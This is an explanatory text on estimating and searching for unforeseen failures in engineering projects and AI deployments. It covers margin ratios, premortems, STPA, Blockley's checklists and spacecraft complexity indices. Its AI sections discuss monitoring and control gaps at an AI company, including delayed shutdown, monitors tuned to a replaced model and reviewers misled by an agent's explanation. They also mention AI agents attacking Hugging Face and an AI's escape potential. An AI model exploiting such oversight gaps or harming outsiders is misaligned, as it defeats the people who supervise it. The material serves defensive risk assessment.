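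Using a margin ratio can also make a machine look safer because its team searched for fewer ways it could fail. Suppose one team lists 50 ways its machine could fail and calculates a known risk of 1 in 200. Another team, with a nearly identical machine, lists five and calculates 1 in 2,000. A margin ratio of 4 adds four times the known risk to each figure, giving totals of 1 in 40 and 1 in 400.

Official figures may tend to be too low even when a team is honest and careful, because the team may stop looking for risks too soon. Youngblood and Dezfuli observe that people usually build a risk model to show that a system is safe enough, and put less effort into it once the answer looks good enough. A model that understates the risk may therefore get less scrutiny than one that overstates it.

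Benjamin and colleagues tie the hidden risk to the known risk because repairs often protect against more than the fault that prompted them. After Columbia, for instance, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, which also helped it find damage from small meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that narrow repairs don't have this effect. Suppose a project has a known risk of 1 in 200 and hidden risks of 4 in 200, and the team fits a second valve that only halves the known risk. Assuming that the hidden risk is still four times the known risk would cut the estimated total from 1 in 40 to 1 in 80, but the real total is 0.0025 + 0.0200 = 0.0225, or about 1 in 44. An assessor should therefore ask what kind of repair lowered the official figure before lowering the reserve as well.

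### When the official figure is tiny

Some projects claim risks far smaller than 1 in 200. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is only the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of X given A, which is what the official figure measures. Suppose a report claims a risk of 1 in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The total is

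0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. About ten of those eleven parts come from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the calculation within the same argument would hardly change the total.

The correction matters much less when the official figure is larger. If the official figure were 1 in 200, with the same chance of a flaw and a 1 in 20 chance of disaster if there is one, the total would be about 1 in 183. The same reasoning applies to extreme confidence in anything. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that gives one candidate a more than 99.9999999 per cent chance of winning. Most of the remaining doubt about the result should come from the possibility that the model is wrong.

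A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and papers can have serious flaws without being retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. A long argument also has many steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of one type of catastrophe was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the claimed risk.

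They divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation, which gives an assessor three places to look.

| Where the error is | Example |
|---|---|
| Theory | In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody knew that radioactivity heats it |
| Model | The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 |
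| Calculation | A mix-up of units led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter |

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the real risk is lower than claimed, but they point out that when the official figure is almost zero, the real risk can't be much lower. They also consider the objection that their own argument may be flawed. They reply that even someone 90 per cent sure of this should still raise a claimed risk of 1 in a billion considerably. If their method gives 1 in a million, for example, that person should settle on about 1 in 10 million.

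The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument fails. In the 1 in a million example, changing this chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 lowers the total risk to about 1.1 in a million, while changing it to 1 in 10 raises the total to about 1,000 in a million. For many engineering projects, the base rate provides a starting point, which partly answers the objection that the formula only replaces one unknown with another. For example, if the argument for a new rocket's safety is wrong, we can start from the failure rate of new rockets, which we know roughly.

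Adding a second argument can help more than improving the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the example falls to about 1.1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for using three arguments in this way. The benefit shrinks if the arguments share an assumption, as two arguments from the same team often will.

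### Scoring an AI agent before release

A hypothetical company has an AI agent that handles customers' complaints for 400 online shops. The current version drafts replies for staff to send. The next version will also issue refunds, and the company wants it running before Christmas. An assessor scores it on each condition in turn.

| Condition | What the assessor finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | No earlier version could send money | High |
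| Complexity and coupling | One login to the payment service covers all 400 shops, and refunds go out in seconds | High |
| Late feedback | Shops check refunds once a month, but can reverse them for only ten days | High |
| Earlier surprises | The trial produced 24 anomalies, 9 of them the only one of their kind, and the team explained most of them | Medium |
| Unearned confidence | An engineer puts the chance of a serious failure in the first year at 1 in 20, and the product manager at 1 in 5,000 | High |
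| Schedule pressure | The launch date is fixed, and a delay cut testing from ten weeks to six | Medium |

This release would probably belong near 4 in the table of margin ratios. But the company has no full risk assessment of similar agents that have been used for years. Suppose its staff guess that the known risks give a 1 in 500 chance of a serious failure in the first year, and that this guess could be wrong by a factor of 20 in either direction. With a ratio of 4, the total risk could be between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5. Arguing about the ratio would be a waste of time, because choosing 9 instead of 2 would only multiply the total by 3.3.

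The company's own history may be a better guide. If two of its last eight comparable releases had serious problems that nobody had listed, the assessor could start with an estimate of about 1 in 4, though eight releases is a very small sample.

The assessor can still use the scores to rank some of the company's options, without estimating a probability or weighting the conditions. For example, the company could launch in ten shops, give each shop its own login, and hold every refund for two days so that a person can check it. These changes would lower the scores for coupling and late feedback without raising any others, so if the conditions matter at all, this version is less likely to fail unexpectedly.

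Suppose the company's other option is to keep the shared login but wait until February and finish the tests. That plan has less schedule pressure than the ten-shop launch but more coupling. The scores alone can't show which plan is safer because nobody knows how much weight each condition deserves, and adding them up would hide that uncertainty. The assessor can recommend reducing both coupling and schedule pressure, or admit that choosing between the plans is a judgement.

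### A scheme made for AI

Williams and Yampolskiy designed a scoring scheme for AI systems. It leads to safety measures instead of a probability, so it doesn't need a figure for known risk.

The assessor first considers how likely people are to step in before an accident. This involves recording how soon the system's output takes effect, how often anyone watches the system, how easy it is to see what it is doing, and how easy it is to correct. The last two get scores from 0 to 5. The assessor then lists the things the AI can affect, called targets, and estimates the worst that a hostile person could do with control of each. This avoids having to imagine how the AI itself would go wrong. For the refund agent, the assessor can ask how much a thief could steal with its login.

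Each target also gets two ratings from tables. The first uses coupling and complexity to rate the risk of a system accident, from low to catastrophic. The second uses the amount of energy in the system, and how poorly people understand the technology for the scale at which they use it, to rate the likely damage and how far from the operators it could reach. Finally, the AI gets a level from 0 to 3 for its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape confinement, and how human it seems.

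Simple rules turn the ratings into advice. If an AI acts quickly and people can't easily see what it is doing, it needs an additional monitor. If it is hard to correct and can't be switched off, it needs a backup that doesn't use AI. Any AI at level 2 or above needs the security one would use against a weak human adversary. The refund agent would probably reach level 2 for autonomy because it pursues goals through repeated interaction with its surroundings, so the company should not give it any login that would be unsafe to give a dishonest temporary worker.

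Their own examples show the limits of such scoring. They estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most about $200 of damage by moving around a home. They add in a footnote that a similar robot had since become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. They also scored HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They rated its escape potential at level 2 in hindsight, but at level 0 based on what people believed before the mission, because its engineers had called it perfectly safe. An assessor who accepts a team's assurances could make the same mistake with a real system.

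The energy scale suits power stations and chemical plants but does not suit software well. The scheme counts computers as low-energy systems, so when the gap in understanding is low or medium, it rates the likely damage as low and limited to the system's own staff and users. But an agent with internet access can harm outsiders while using very little energy, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

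The scheme also leaves out deadlines, earlier surprises and whether managers listen to bad news, so it would give the refund agent the same ratings in a calm year as in the rush before Christmas. The six conditions don't cover how bad a failure would be. If the company capped refunds at £20 each and £500 a day, the agent might be just as likely to fail in an unforeseen way, but the failure would cost much less.

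## Searching for the failures that the conditions point to

After scoring a project on the conditions, an assessor still has to find particular failures that the team can test for or prevent. If a project scores high on complexity, for example, the team has nothing specific to repair until somebody notices a problem such as a login that 400 shops share.

Teams often skip this search. Browning and Ramasesh explain in MIT Sloan Management Review that many planners don't want to spend money on a project that may never happen, and once the project is approved, its managers feel they are already late.

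### Rating a project part by part

The simplest way to start is to divide the project into parts and ask how much the team knows about each. *Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture* (Loch, Solt and Bailey, 2006; the draft of their 2008 paper) explains why this can work. A plan treats every factor it leaves out as if it were fixed. A company that plans to sell through agents assumes, usually without saying so, that its customers will keep using agents. Managers can't list all such assumptions, but for each part of the project they can say how much experience they have, how many of the influences on it they have met before, and how many tests they have run.

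Their case is Escend Technologies, a Silicon Valley start-up whose software connected makers of electronic components with the independent representatives who sold them. By mid-2003 Escend had spent $16 million of its investors' money, was spending $650,000 a month, and wanted $6 million more. Elaine Bailey, a partner at one of the investors, took over as interim chief executive and had three weeks to decide whether to recommend more funding. She divided the company's troubles into ten areas.

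| Problem area | Rating |
|---|---|
| Whether customers needed the product, and whether the industry was ready for it (two areas) | High potential for unknown unknowns |
| What the product could do | Foreseeable, with a possible unknown unknown |
| Senior managers, sales staff, number of employees, scattered offices, software developers (five areas) | Foreseeable |
| Monthly spending | Ordinary variation |
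| Customer support | Not a problem |

It was fairly clear what to do about some of the worst problems, such as the sales staff reporting $15 million of likely sales when the real figure was $256,000. Bailey set targets and deadlines for these areas, and let 25 of the 30 employees go. She couldn't set targets for the uncertain areas because she didn't know what she would find. Instead she visited customers, analysts and investors who had turned Escend down, and her team kept a whiteboard of assumptions with questions to test each one. For example, Escend promised to help component makers turn a place in a customer's design into an order, so the team asked how often that already happened.

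In October 2003 Bailey told Escend's board that the original business model would not work. Two discoveries over the following year changed the company's strategy. Component makers were moving from independent representatives to distributors, and the market was becoming global, so the product had to handle several languages and currencies. By the end of June 2005 Escend had more than 50 companies in its sales pipeline. Loch and colleagues report that unknown unknowns turned up only in the three areas marked as likely to contain them.

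They acknowledge that one case can show only that such a diagnosis is possible. The case is also weak evidence that the ratings were accurate, because Bailey made the ratings, ran the company and co-wrote the paper, and her team looked hardest for surprises in the areas it had marked. One surprise was that a planned merger collapsed because the other company's investors wanted out, and it isn't clear which of the ten areas that belongs to.

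### The six-by-six grid

A team that chooses which parts of a project to examine may leave one out. Browning and Ramasesh's grid reduces this risk by crossing the six factors with six parts that every project has, which gives 36 places to look. Browning lists the parts as the project's intended result, the process of producing it, the organisation that does the work, and the project's tools, goals, and context.

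*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write software. Three of the weaknesses it describes can fill cells of the grid.

| Cell | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Dynamism in the tools | The company replaces the agent's model overnight, but its monitoring is still adjusted to the old model |
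| Complexity in the organisation | The same policies govern the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the alerts about its behaviour, so pressure to work faster can weaken all three together |
| Mindlessness in the process | A reviewer reads the agent's explanation with the code, and checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether it is safe |

Each cell suggests an action. For example, the third failure can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time, so the company might have reviewers read the code before they see the explanation. Carlucci and colleagues did not use the grid, and someone else might put these failures in different cells, but that doesn't matter much as long as someone looks for the failures.

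Few teams have time to search 36 places thoroughly, so they can use the scores to decide the order. If a project scores high on complexity and dynamism, the assessor can start with the 12 cells in those two rows. Browning suggests eleven ways to search, including long interviews with people affected by the project, an independent review of its plans, and rewards for people who bring bad news. He recommends starting from the records of earlier projects but warns against relying on them completely. The grid has no row for late feedback, so it is worth asking in every cell how soon anybody would notice the failure.

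### The premortem

These searches fail if people keep their suspicions to themselves. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to make speaking up easier. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the steps:

1. The leader explains the plan to the team.
2. The leader tells everyone to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness or office politics.
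4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

One of Klein's examples is a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent team member said that the program would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem brought out what team members already knew, and they could speak without seeming disloyal because the exercise required everyone to explain a failure.

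The technique comes from an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein later wrote that this kind of hindsight improves the ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30 per cent. But Collins points out that the experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons, so a team's extra reasons may all be trivial.

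In 2010 Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. Lowering confidence is useful when people overrate a plan, but it also reduces support for good plans. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

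Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring what an assessor wants to know. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find the risks in a real project's plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse. Expert judges found that teams using a premortem named more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at naming the unexpected problems that the real project had run into. But the study had only about twenty teams.

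A thesis, *Improving Planning*, also measured performance. Fifty-two Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises, and the teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls without taking longer. The thesis also compared premortems with imagining the worst case. The number of reasons people gave did not differ significantly in an experiment with 72 people, but the premortem produced more in another with 82. Part of the benefit may therefore come from thinking about bad outcomes at all. None of these experiments tested whether premortems prevented failures in real engineering projects, and the cadets' fouls are the closest substitute.

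Premortems can also point people towards the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that they reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame bad luck, the weather and other things outside their control. A leader could counter this by asking everyone to include at least one reason that involves their own work.

It is better to collect the reasons before anyone sees the risk register, because people looking at a list tend to overlook what is missing from it. Separate lists also make it possible to estimate how many failures nobody listed, using the earlier calculation for two proofreaders. Suppose two engineers each write down 12 plausible ways to fail, and 4 are on both lists. Together they have found 20, and the estimated total is 12 × 12 / 4 = 36, so about 16 are missing. The real number would again be higher if the engineers tend to miss the same failures.

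### System-theoretic process analysis

People in a premortem write down whatever occurs to them. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed from her view of accidents, analysts instead go through every action that one part of a system can take to control another. The controlling part can be a program, a machine or a manager. It needs to send commands and receive feedback, and either can go wrong even when every component does what its designers intended.

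*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor, 2024), an article published by the computing association USENIX, illustrates the method with a Google program called the quota rightsizer. Each of the company's internal services has a quota of computing resources. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the rightsizer reduces the quota to avoid waste. The table shows the analysis of this control loop step by step.

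| Step | Meaning | In the quota example |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Outcomes that the people responsible will not accept | A service that people depend on stops working |
| Hazards | States of the whole system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough | A service's quota is smaller than it needs |
| Control structure | A diagram of who controls what, and what feedback they get | The rightsizer changes quotas, and the quota system reports how much each service uses |
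| Unsafe control actions | Commands that create a hazard in some situation | The rightsizer cuts a quota below what the service needs |
| Causal scenarios | Explanations of how this could happen | The reported use is too low |

For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The analyst then looks for the causes of each dangerous case. The controller may make a bad decision, its feedback may be wrong or missing, its command may not arrive, or the thing it controls may not respond properly.

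Suppose a service has a quota of 1,000 units and uses 900, but one of the programs that collect usage data fails, and the reported usage is 300. The rightsizer cuts the quota to 400, as designed, and the service no longer has enough. More testing of the rule for cutting quotas would not reveal this problem, because the error is in the usage figure the rule receives. Google's engineers had paid much more attention to the rule than to the usage feedback.

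In 2021 Google had an outage of this kind. The rightsizer received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. In STPA's terms, the system was in a hazardous state for weeks before the loss, and people could have corrected it at any time if they had known.

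Falzone and Treynor wrote after the outage, so the example explains the method but doesn't show that it would have caught the fault. They also report that Google used the method on other systems and found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage, and that each analysis took weeks of engineers' time. Google says the method lets it discover unknown unknowns in software. But Falzone and Treynor don't estimate how many of the scenarios would ever have happened, and Google both did the analysis and judged its success.

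### What the method found in a frontier AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their generic AI company. They had no access to a real company's operations, so they reconstructed the controls from what AI developers have published. In their control structure, a safety team, a software engineer and a coding agent all affect the company's code.

One hazard is that the safeguards don't match what the model can do. One unsafe action is the safety team shutting down the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team could be late because the alert is waiting in a queue, or because they see the danger but need approval to act. In the public material, human review of a suspicious session comes about 30 minutes after the session ends, and some sessions last for hours. A harmful action at the start of a four-hour session might go unseen for four and a half hours unless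 an automatic filter blocks it. Testing the model alone would not reveal this delay, because it comes from how the company operates.

They used two other methods. In one, they treated a company's published safety policies as a description of its controls and looked for gaps. The policies mention pausing or restricting a model but don't say who may do it, though they do name someone who may allow a temporary deployment before a full audit is complete. In the other method, they looked for ordinary changes that add up to a hazard, and identified the three failures in the grid above.

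Carlucci and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's abilities or behaviour would have missed all these findings. They infer this from what such tests examine, and did not run any for comparison. They also have not confirmed that any of the weaknesses exists in a real company. For example, a developer may have appointed somebody to pause its models without publishing the name. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the findings, because the likelihood and severity of each one can't be judged from public information.

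The analysis also depends on what people choose to include. The control structure contains one agent, so it would not have shown the 1,200 agents communicating in OpenAI's test unless somebody had added the links between them. An earlier study, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), explicitly leaves systems with several agents for later work. Kroll and colleagues warn that an analysis is valid only within the boundaries analysts set for it, and that the more detailed it is, the more easily people take it as proof of safety.

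AI tools can introduce further gaps. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 scenarios and a second copy group them into about 30 types, and they caution that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model for safety analysis and identified hazards such as unlogged calls to the model and reports released with unresolved errors.

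### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety if it would probably have missed the flaw anyway. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a project contains a serious hidden flaw, and that a search would find such a flaw half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that there is a flaw falls only to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.43.

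If that is still too high, the team has to protect the project against a failure it can't identify. The most direct way is to simplify the project. For example, if nobody understands how the refund agent will handle orders paid for partly with gift cards, the company could leave those refunds out. The company can also add spare capacity that helps whatever the cause, such as enough trained staff to process refunds by hand for a week if the agent has to be switched off.

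Another option is to expose the project to real use in stages. Each stage has to last long enough for failures to show. If shops check their refunds once a month, a two-week trial in ten shops could end before any of them had checked, and a lack of reported failures would then be weak evidence that refunds work.

Loch and colleagues offer a guide to choosing between planning, trial and error, and parallel trials. The choice depends on the project's complexity and its unforeseeable uncertainty, meaning how likely it is that the team has missed something important.

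| | Low unforeseeable uncertainty | High unforeseeable uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | Plan the project and manage its known risks | Use trial and error, and be ready to change the plan completely |
| **High complexity** | Try several approaches in parallel and choose the best | Try several approaches in parallel, and keep them all going until the unknowns have emerged |

Planning alone can fail when uncertainty is high. The builders of Circored, a plant in Trinidad that turned ore into iron by a new process, managed their known risks carefully. But when they scaled the process up from the laboratory, dust circulated where it should not have and material stuck to the pipe walls. They needed two years of trial and error to make the plant run steadily. They could use this approach because the failures were visible and the plant survived them.

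When a project is also complex, trial and error can produce the best version of a poor idea. A company might spend months adjusting its refund agent's instructions when an ordinary online form would have worked better. It would learn this sooner by trying both at the same time.

For evidence, Loch and colleagues cite a study of 65 start-ups in Shanghai, each of which completed a ten-page questionnaire and a two-hour interview. The published version, *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, reports on 58. It found that planning was sufficient when complexity and uncertainty were both low, and that trial and error had the most potential when uncertainty was high. Parallel trials were better when both were high, provided the company could delay its choice until it knew how each trial really performed in the market.

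This supports the table, but the researchers measured uncertainty, complexity and success after the fact. A founder whose company had struggled might remember its problems as less foreseeable than they were. The researchers also measured business success rather than accidents. A start-up can abandon a product that sells badly, but the harm from a reactor meltdown can't be undone, so on a dangerous project the parallel trials have to be prototypes or small experiments.

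Suppose a team tries three approaches, each with a 60 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three will fail 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, of the time. Now suppose that the three share a component with a 20 per cent chance of ruining them all, and that otherwise each fails half the time. Each approach still has a 60 per cent chance of failing, but the chance that all three fail rises to

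0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.30.

If the team has to choose one approach before the unknowns emerge, and chooses no better than at random, its chance of failure is back to 60 per cent. Parallel trials are therefore worth running only if the approaches really differ and the team has the resources to keep them going until the unknowns emerge.

The team can also wait, which helps if it will learn something in the meantime, for instance because another company is about to fly a similar rocket or a laboratory is still investigating an unexplained crack. Google's quota cut was delayed for weeks, and nobody learned anything in that time. Before a team agrees to a delay, it should write down what it expects to learn and who will be looking.

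## Whether a checklist of conditions predicts failure

When an assessor scores a project on the six conditions, raises its official risk and sends people to search it for problems, the assessor is assuming that projects with these conditions fail more often than others. Few researchers have tested this assumption, and most of those who tried started with a collection of disasters.

### The lists of Pugsley and Blockley

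The British engineer Alfred Pugsley made perhaps the earliest full attempt at such a checklist. In *The Prediction of Proneness to Structural Accidents* (1973), he proposed identifying the significant features of past structural failures and assessing each new structure against them. He also suggested a way to compare the judgements of several engineers.

Pugsley thought the "engineering climate" around a project affects its safety much as the weather affects people's health. David Blockley's *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety* (1980) lists the pressures Pugsley included in this climate: political, financial, scientific, professional and industrial. One of Pugsley's examples was the British airship R101, which crashed in France in 1930 on its first flight to India. The Air Minister wanted the airship ready for his journey that October, and its engineers were competing with the engineers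 of the R100, an airship that had just flown to Canada. These pressures left too little time for test flights and modifications.

Blockley, a civil engineer at the University of Bristol, developed the idea in *Predicting the Likelihood of Structural Accidents* (1975). His book lists 25 statements that would be true of a safe project, such as that the form of the structure has been well tried. For each statement, the assessor marks how confident they are that it is true and how much it matters, then multiplies the two marks. Both marks run from 0.2 to 1, with higher marks for lower confidence and for greater importance. A statement of very high importance that the assessor hardly believes adds 1 × 1 = 1 point. A statement of high importance that the assessor believes with high confidence adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 points.

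In *Analysis of Structural Failures* (1977), Blockley scored 23 major accidents and one existing structure, and ranked the accidents by how inevitable they looked. In his book, he adds up the points for each statement across the 23 accidents, for a maximum of 23. The last column of the table addresses whether someone could have scored the statement before the accident.

| What was wrong | Total points | Could somebody have scored it beforehand? |
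|---|---|---|
| The design contained an error | 15.48 | Only by finding the error |
| The builders made an error | 11.88 | Only roughly, from their record |
| There was too little research to rely on | 10.88 | Yes, by reading the research |
| The structure behaved in a new way | 6.52 | Only as a suspicion |
| A basic dimension or proportion jumped | 5.00 | Yes, from the drawings |
| The surrounding pressures were bad | 4.48 | Yes, mostly |
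| The designers lacked experience | 2.48 | Yes |

Blockley concluded that human error was the main cause of these failures. But an assessor needs statements that can be checked before a failure, and the ones with the highest totals mostly describe what investigators found afterwards. Apart from the lack of research, the statements that are easiest to check in advance have low totals.

### Scoring the Quebec Bridge

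The book also contains a more elaborate version of the method that uses fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. Blockley tried it on the Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907. These are some of his judgements.

| Statement | Judgement |
|---|---|
| The form of the structure is unlikely to have an unknown effect | Absolutely false |
| The designers have enough research to rely on | Absolutely false |
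| The procedures for checking calculations are adequate | Very false |
| There is no undue financial pressure | Very false |
| There is no undue political pressure | False |
| The design consultants have enough experience | Fairly false |
| The construction company has enough experience | Left open |

The method then combined the judgements into a verdict on the statement that the bridge was perfectly safe. The first judgement in the table determined the verdict, because nobody properly understood how the bridge's huge compression members would behave. This agrees with the earlier bridge historians' findings, but Blockley already knew which members had buckled.

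Blockley acknowledged this problem, reporting an objection from Alastair Walker, co-author of the study of bridge collapses, that the designers would have given quite different answers while they were still designing. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people told how an episode ended think that ending was more likely than people who aren't told. They also tend to believe they would have seen it coming. So even a scorer who tries to ignore the collapse will probably judge the designers too harshly.

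### Why the accidents alone can't show that a list works

Even after correcting for hindsight, Blockley would lack a fair comparison with sound structures. Suppose 3 of his 23 accidents (13 per cent) involved inexperienced designers, compared with only 2 per cent of sound structures. Inexperience would then be a serious warning sign, even though few of the accidents involved it. Now suppose that 20 of the 23 had tight budgets, but so did nine in ten sound structures. Knowing that a budget was tight would not help an assessor predict failure.

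One existing structure is not enough to test whether the checklist predicts failure. Even if it had ranked as the safest of the 24, a random ranking would have a one in 24 chance of placing it there, and Blockley knew it was still standing when he assessed it. The accidents he studied weren't a random sample of failures either, since he used only those important enough for somebody to publish a report.

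He also thought the method should have rated the Quebec Bridge's safety as absolutely false, but the result fell slightly short of that. He suggested finding out what the designers had thought at the time, then adjusting the method's rules until it gave that rating to structures that had failed. This would have made things worse, because a method that gave every structure that rating would also pass the test. The NASA margin ratios have a similar weakness, because Benjamin and colleagues fitted them to launch systems whose histories they already knew.

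### An index of spacecraft complexity

A better test would include successes as well as failures. In May 2000, David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation presented a study of more than 40 American spacecraft launched between 1990 and 1999. NASA was then trying to build spacecraft "faster, better, cheaper", and Bearden wanted to know when a mission was too fast and too cheap. Smart, Fryer and Born (2001), in *Exploring the Limits of "Faster, Better, Cheaper" With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, describe his study and their attempt to repeat it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

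Bearden gave each spacecraft a complexity index between 0 and 1. He took 21 features, such as mass, power and data rate, and ranked each spacecraft against the others on each feature. A spacecraft heavier than 80 per cent of the others would get about 0.8 for mass. The index is the average of the 21 ranks. He then fitted curves that show what a spacecraft with index c usually costs and how long it takes to develop:

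cost = 2.23 × e^(3.92c) million dollars (in 1997 prices),

time = 20.4 × e^(1.24c) months.

A spacecraft with an index of 0.5 would therefore cost about $16 million and take 38 months, while one with an index of 0.9 would cost about $76 million and take 62 months. A mission far below either curve had less money or time than is typical for its complexity.

The failures were all among the complex missions. When Goddard's analysts read the points off the published graphs, they got 41 missions, of which five had failed and five were impaired. All ten were among the 14 most complex. If complexity had nothing to do with failure, the chance of this would be about one in a million. (That exaggerates the evidence somewhat, because the cut-off at 14 comes from looking at the results.)

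The index still can't predict which complex mission will fail. By Goddard's figures, Mars Climate Orbiter had an index of 0.89, cost $78 million and took 30 months to develop. Deep Space 1, a probe that tested an ion engine, had an index of 0.90, cost $83 million and took 33 months. Both cost slightly more than the curve predicts and took about half the predicted time. They are at almost the same point on both graphs, but Deep Space 1 completed its main mission and Mars Climate Orbiter was lost.

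Complexity may also be a proxy for another condition, such as a fixed deadline. The Aerospace Corporation (2008) compared 10 planetary missions with 56 Earth-orbiting missions. It found that 30 per cent of the planetary missions were fully successful, compared with 84 per cent of the Earth-orbiting ones. Planetary missions have to launch when the planets are in the right positions, and their schedules slipped by an average of 4 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for Earth-orbiting missions. The lower success rate could be due to fixed launch dates or to the greater difficulty of reaching another planet, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

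### Goddard's attempt to repeat the result

Goddard's experience with small, cheap satellites had been better than Bearden's conclusions suggested, so its analysts had a reason to look for faults in his study. They used 14 features instead of 21 because some of the originals nearly duplicated each other. They also had no data for two of the missions.

Complexity was less closely related to cost in Goddard's data than in Bearden's, and it was barely related to development time, accounting for only 7 per cent of the variation compared with about 45 per cent in Bearden's. Only about half the failed missions had cost less than average for their complexity, but most of them should have if spending too little were a good warning sign.

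Smart and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting the original fit. First, the index closely followed the weight of the spacecraft, so an assessor might do nearly as well using weight alone. Second, about half the missions were not NASA's, and these were generally smaller and simpler. Mixing two different groups can create a relationship that exists in neither. Suppose cost is unrelated to complexity among small satellites, and also among large ones. If the large ones are both costlier and more complex, cost will still rise with complexity when the groups are combined. When the analysts removed the non-NASA missions, the share of the variation in cost that complexity explained fell from 78 to 51 per cent.

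They then built their own model from more than 50 NASA missions. It estimates each mission's chance of success from its cost, schedule, complexity, reliability and use of new technology. They found that the maturity of the technology predicted failure better than the complexity of the spacecraft, which had little relationship with failure. They also sorted the missions into three zones.

| Estimated chance of success | Missions | Failures |
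|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent or more ("fly") | 42 | 1 |
| 51 to 79 per cent ("caution") | 7 | 2 |
| 50 per cent or less ("no-fly") | 6 | 3 |

Flagging every mission below 80 per cent would have caught five of the six failures and wrongly flagged 8 of the 49 successes. But the analysts had fitted the model to these same missions. It has six predictors and was fitted to only six failures, whereas statisticians often recommend at least ten failures per predictor. Even if the model had caught five out of six failures in new missions, that result would be compatible with a true detection rate of only 42 per cent.

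The analysts also scored 13 missions using what was known when each got permission to proceed. Most of these early scores were close to the scores at completion, which suggests that Goddard could have used the model early enough to act on it. But this comparison only tests how stable the scores are, so it isn't evidence that they predict anything.

### Two forecasts for the Mars rovers

Bearden's index got one small test on missions whose outcomes were not yet known. Before NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers landed in January 2004, The Space Review reported that they fell in what Aviation Week had called "a sea of red dots of failure" on his graph of development time, but among mostly successful missions on his graph of cost. Bearden said that NASA was building the rovers very fast but had probably given them enough money.

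Both rovers landed safely and worked for years, although NASA had designed them to last about three months. The cost graph turned out to be right and the schedule graph wrong, but nobody could have told from the graphs alone which to believe before the landing. Afterward, a supporter of the index could cite the cost graph, and a critic could cite the schedule graph. A useful forecast needs a rule, fixed in advance, for combining conflicting results.

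Other fields have few tests of this kind. Wolf's study of oil refineries compared many plants, but it covered resources and accidental releases, not a full list of conditions. Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that predicted misbehaviour in previously unseen AI models, but its predictions were based on training data, not on how the project was run.

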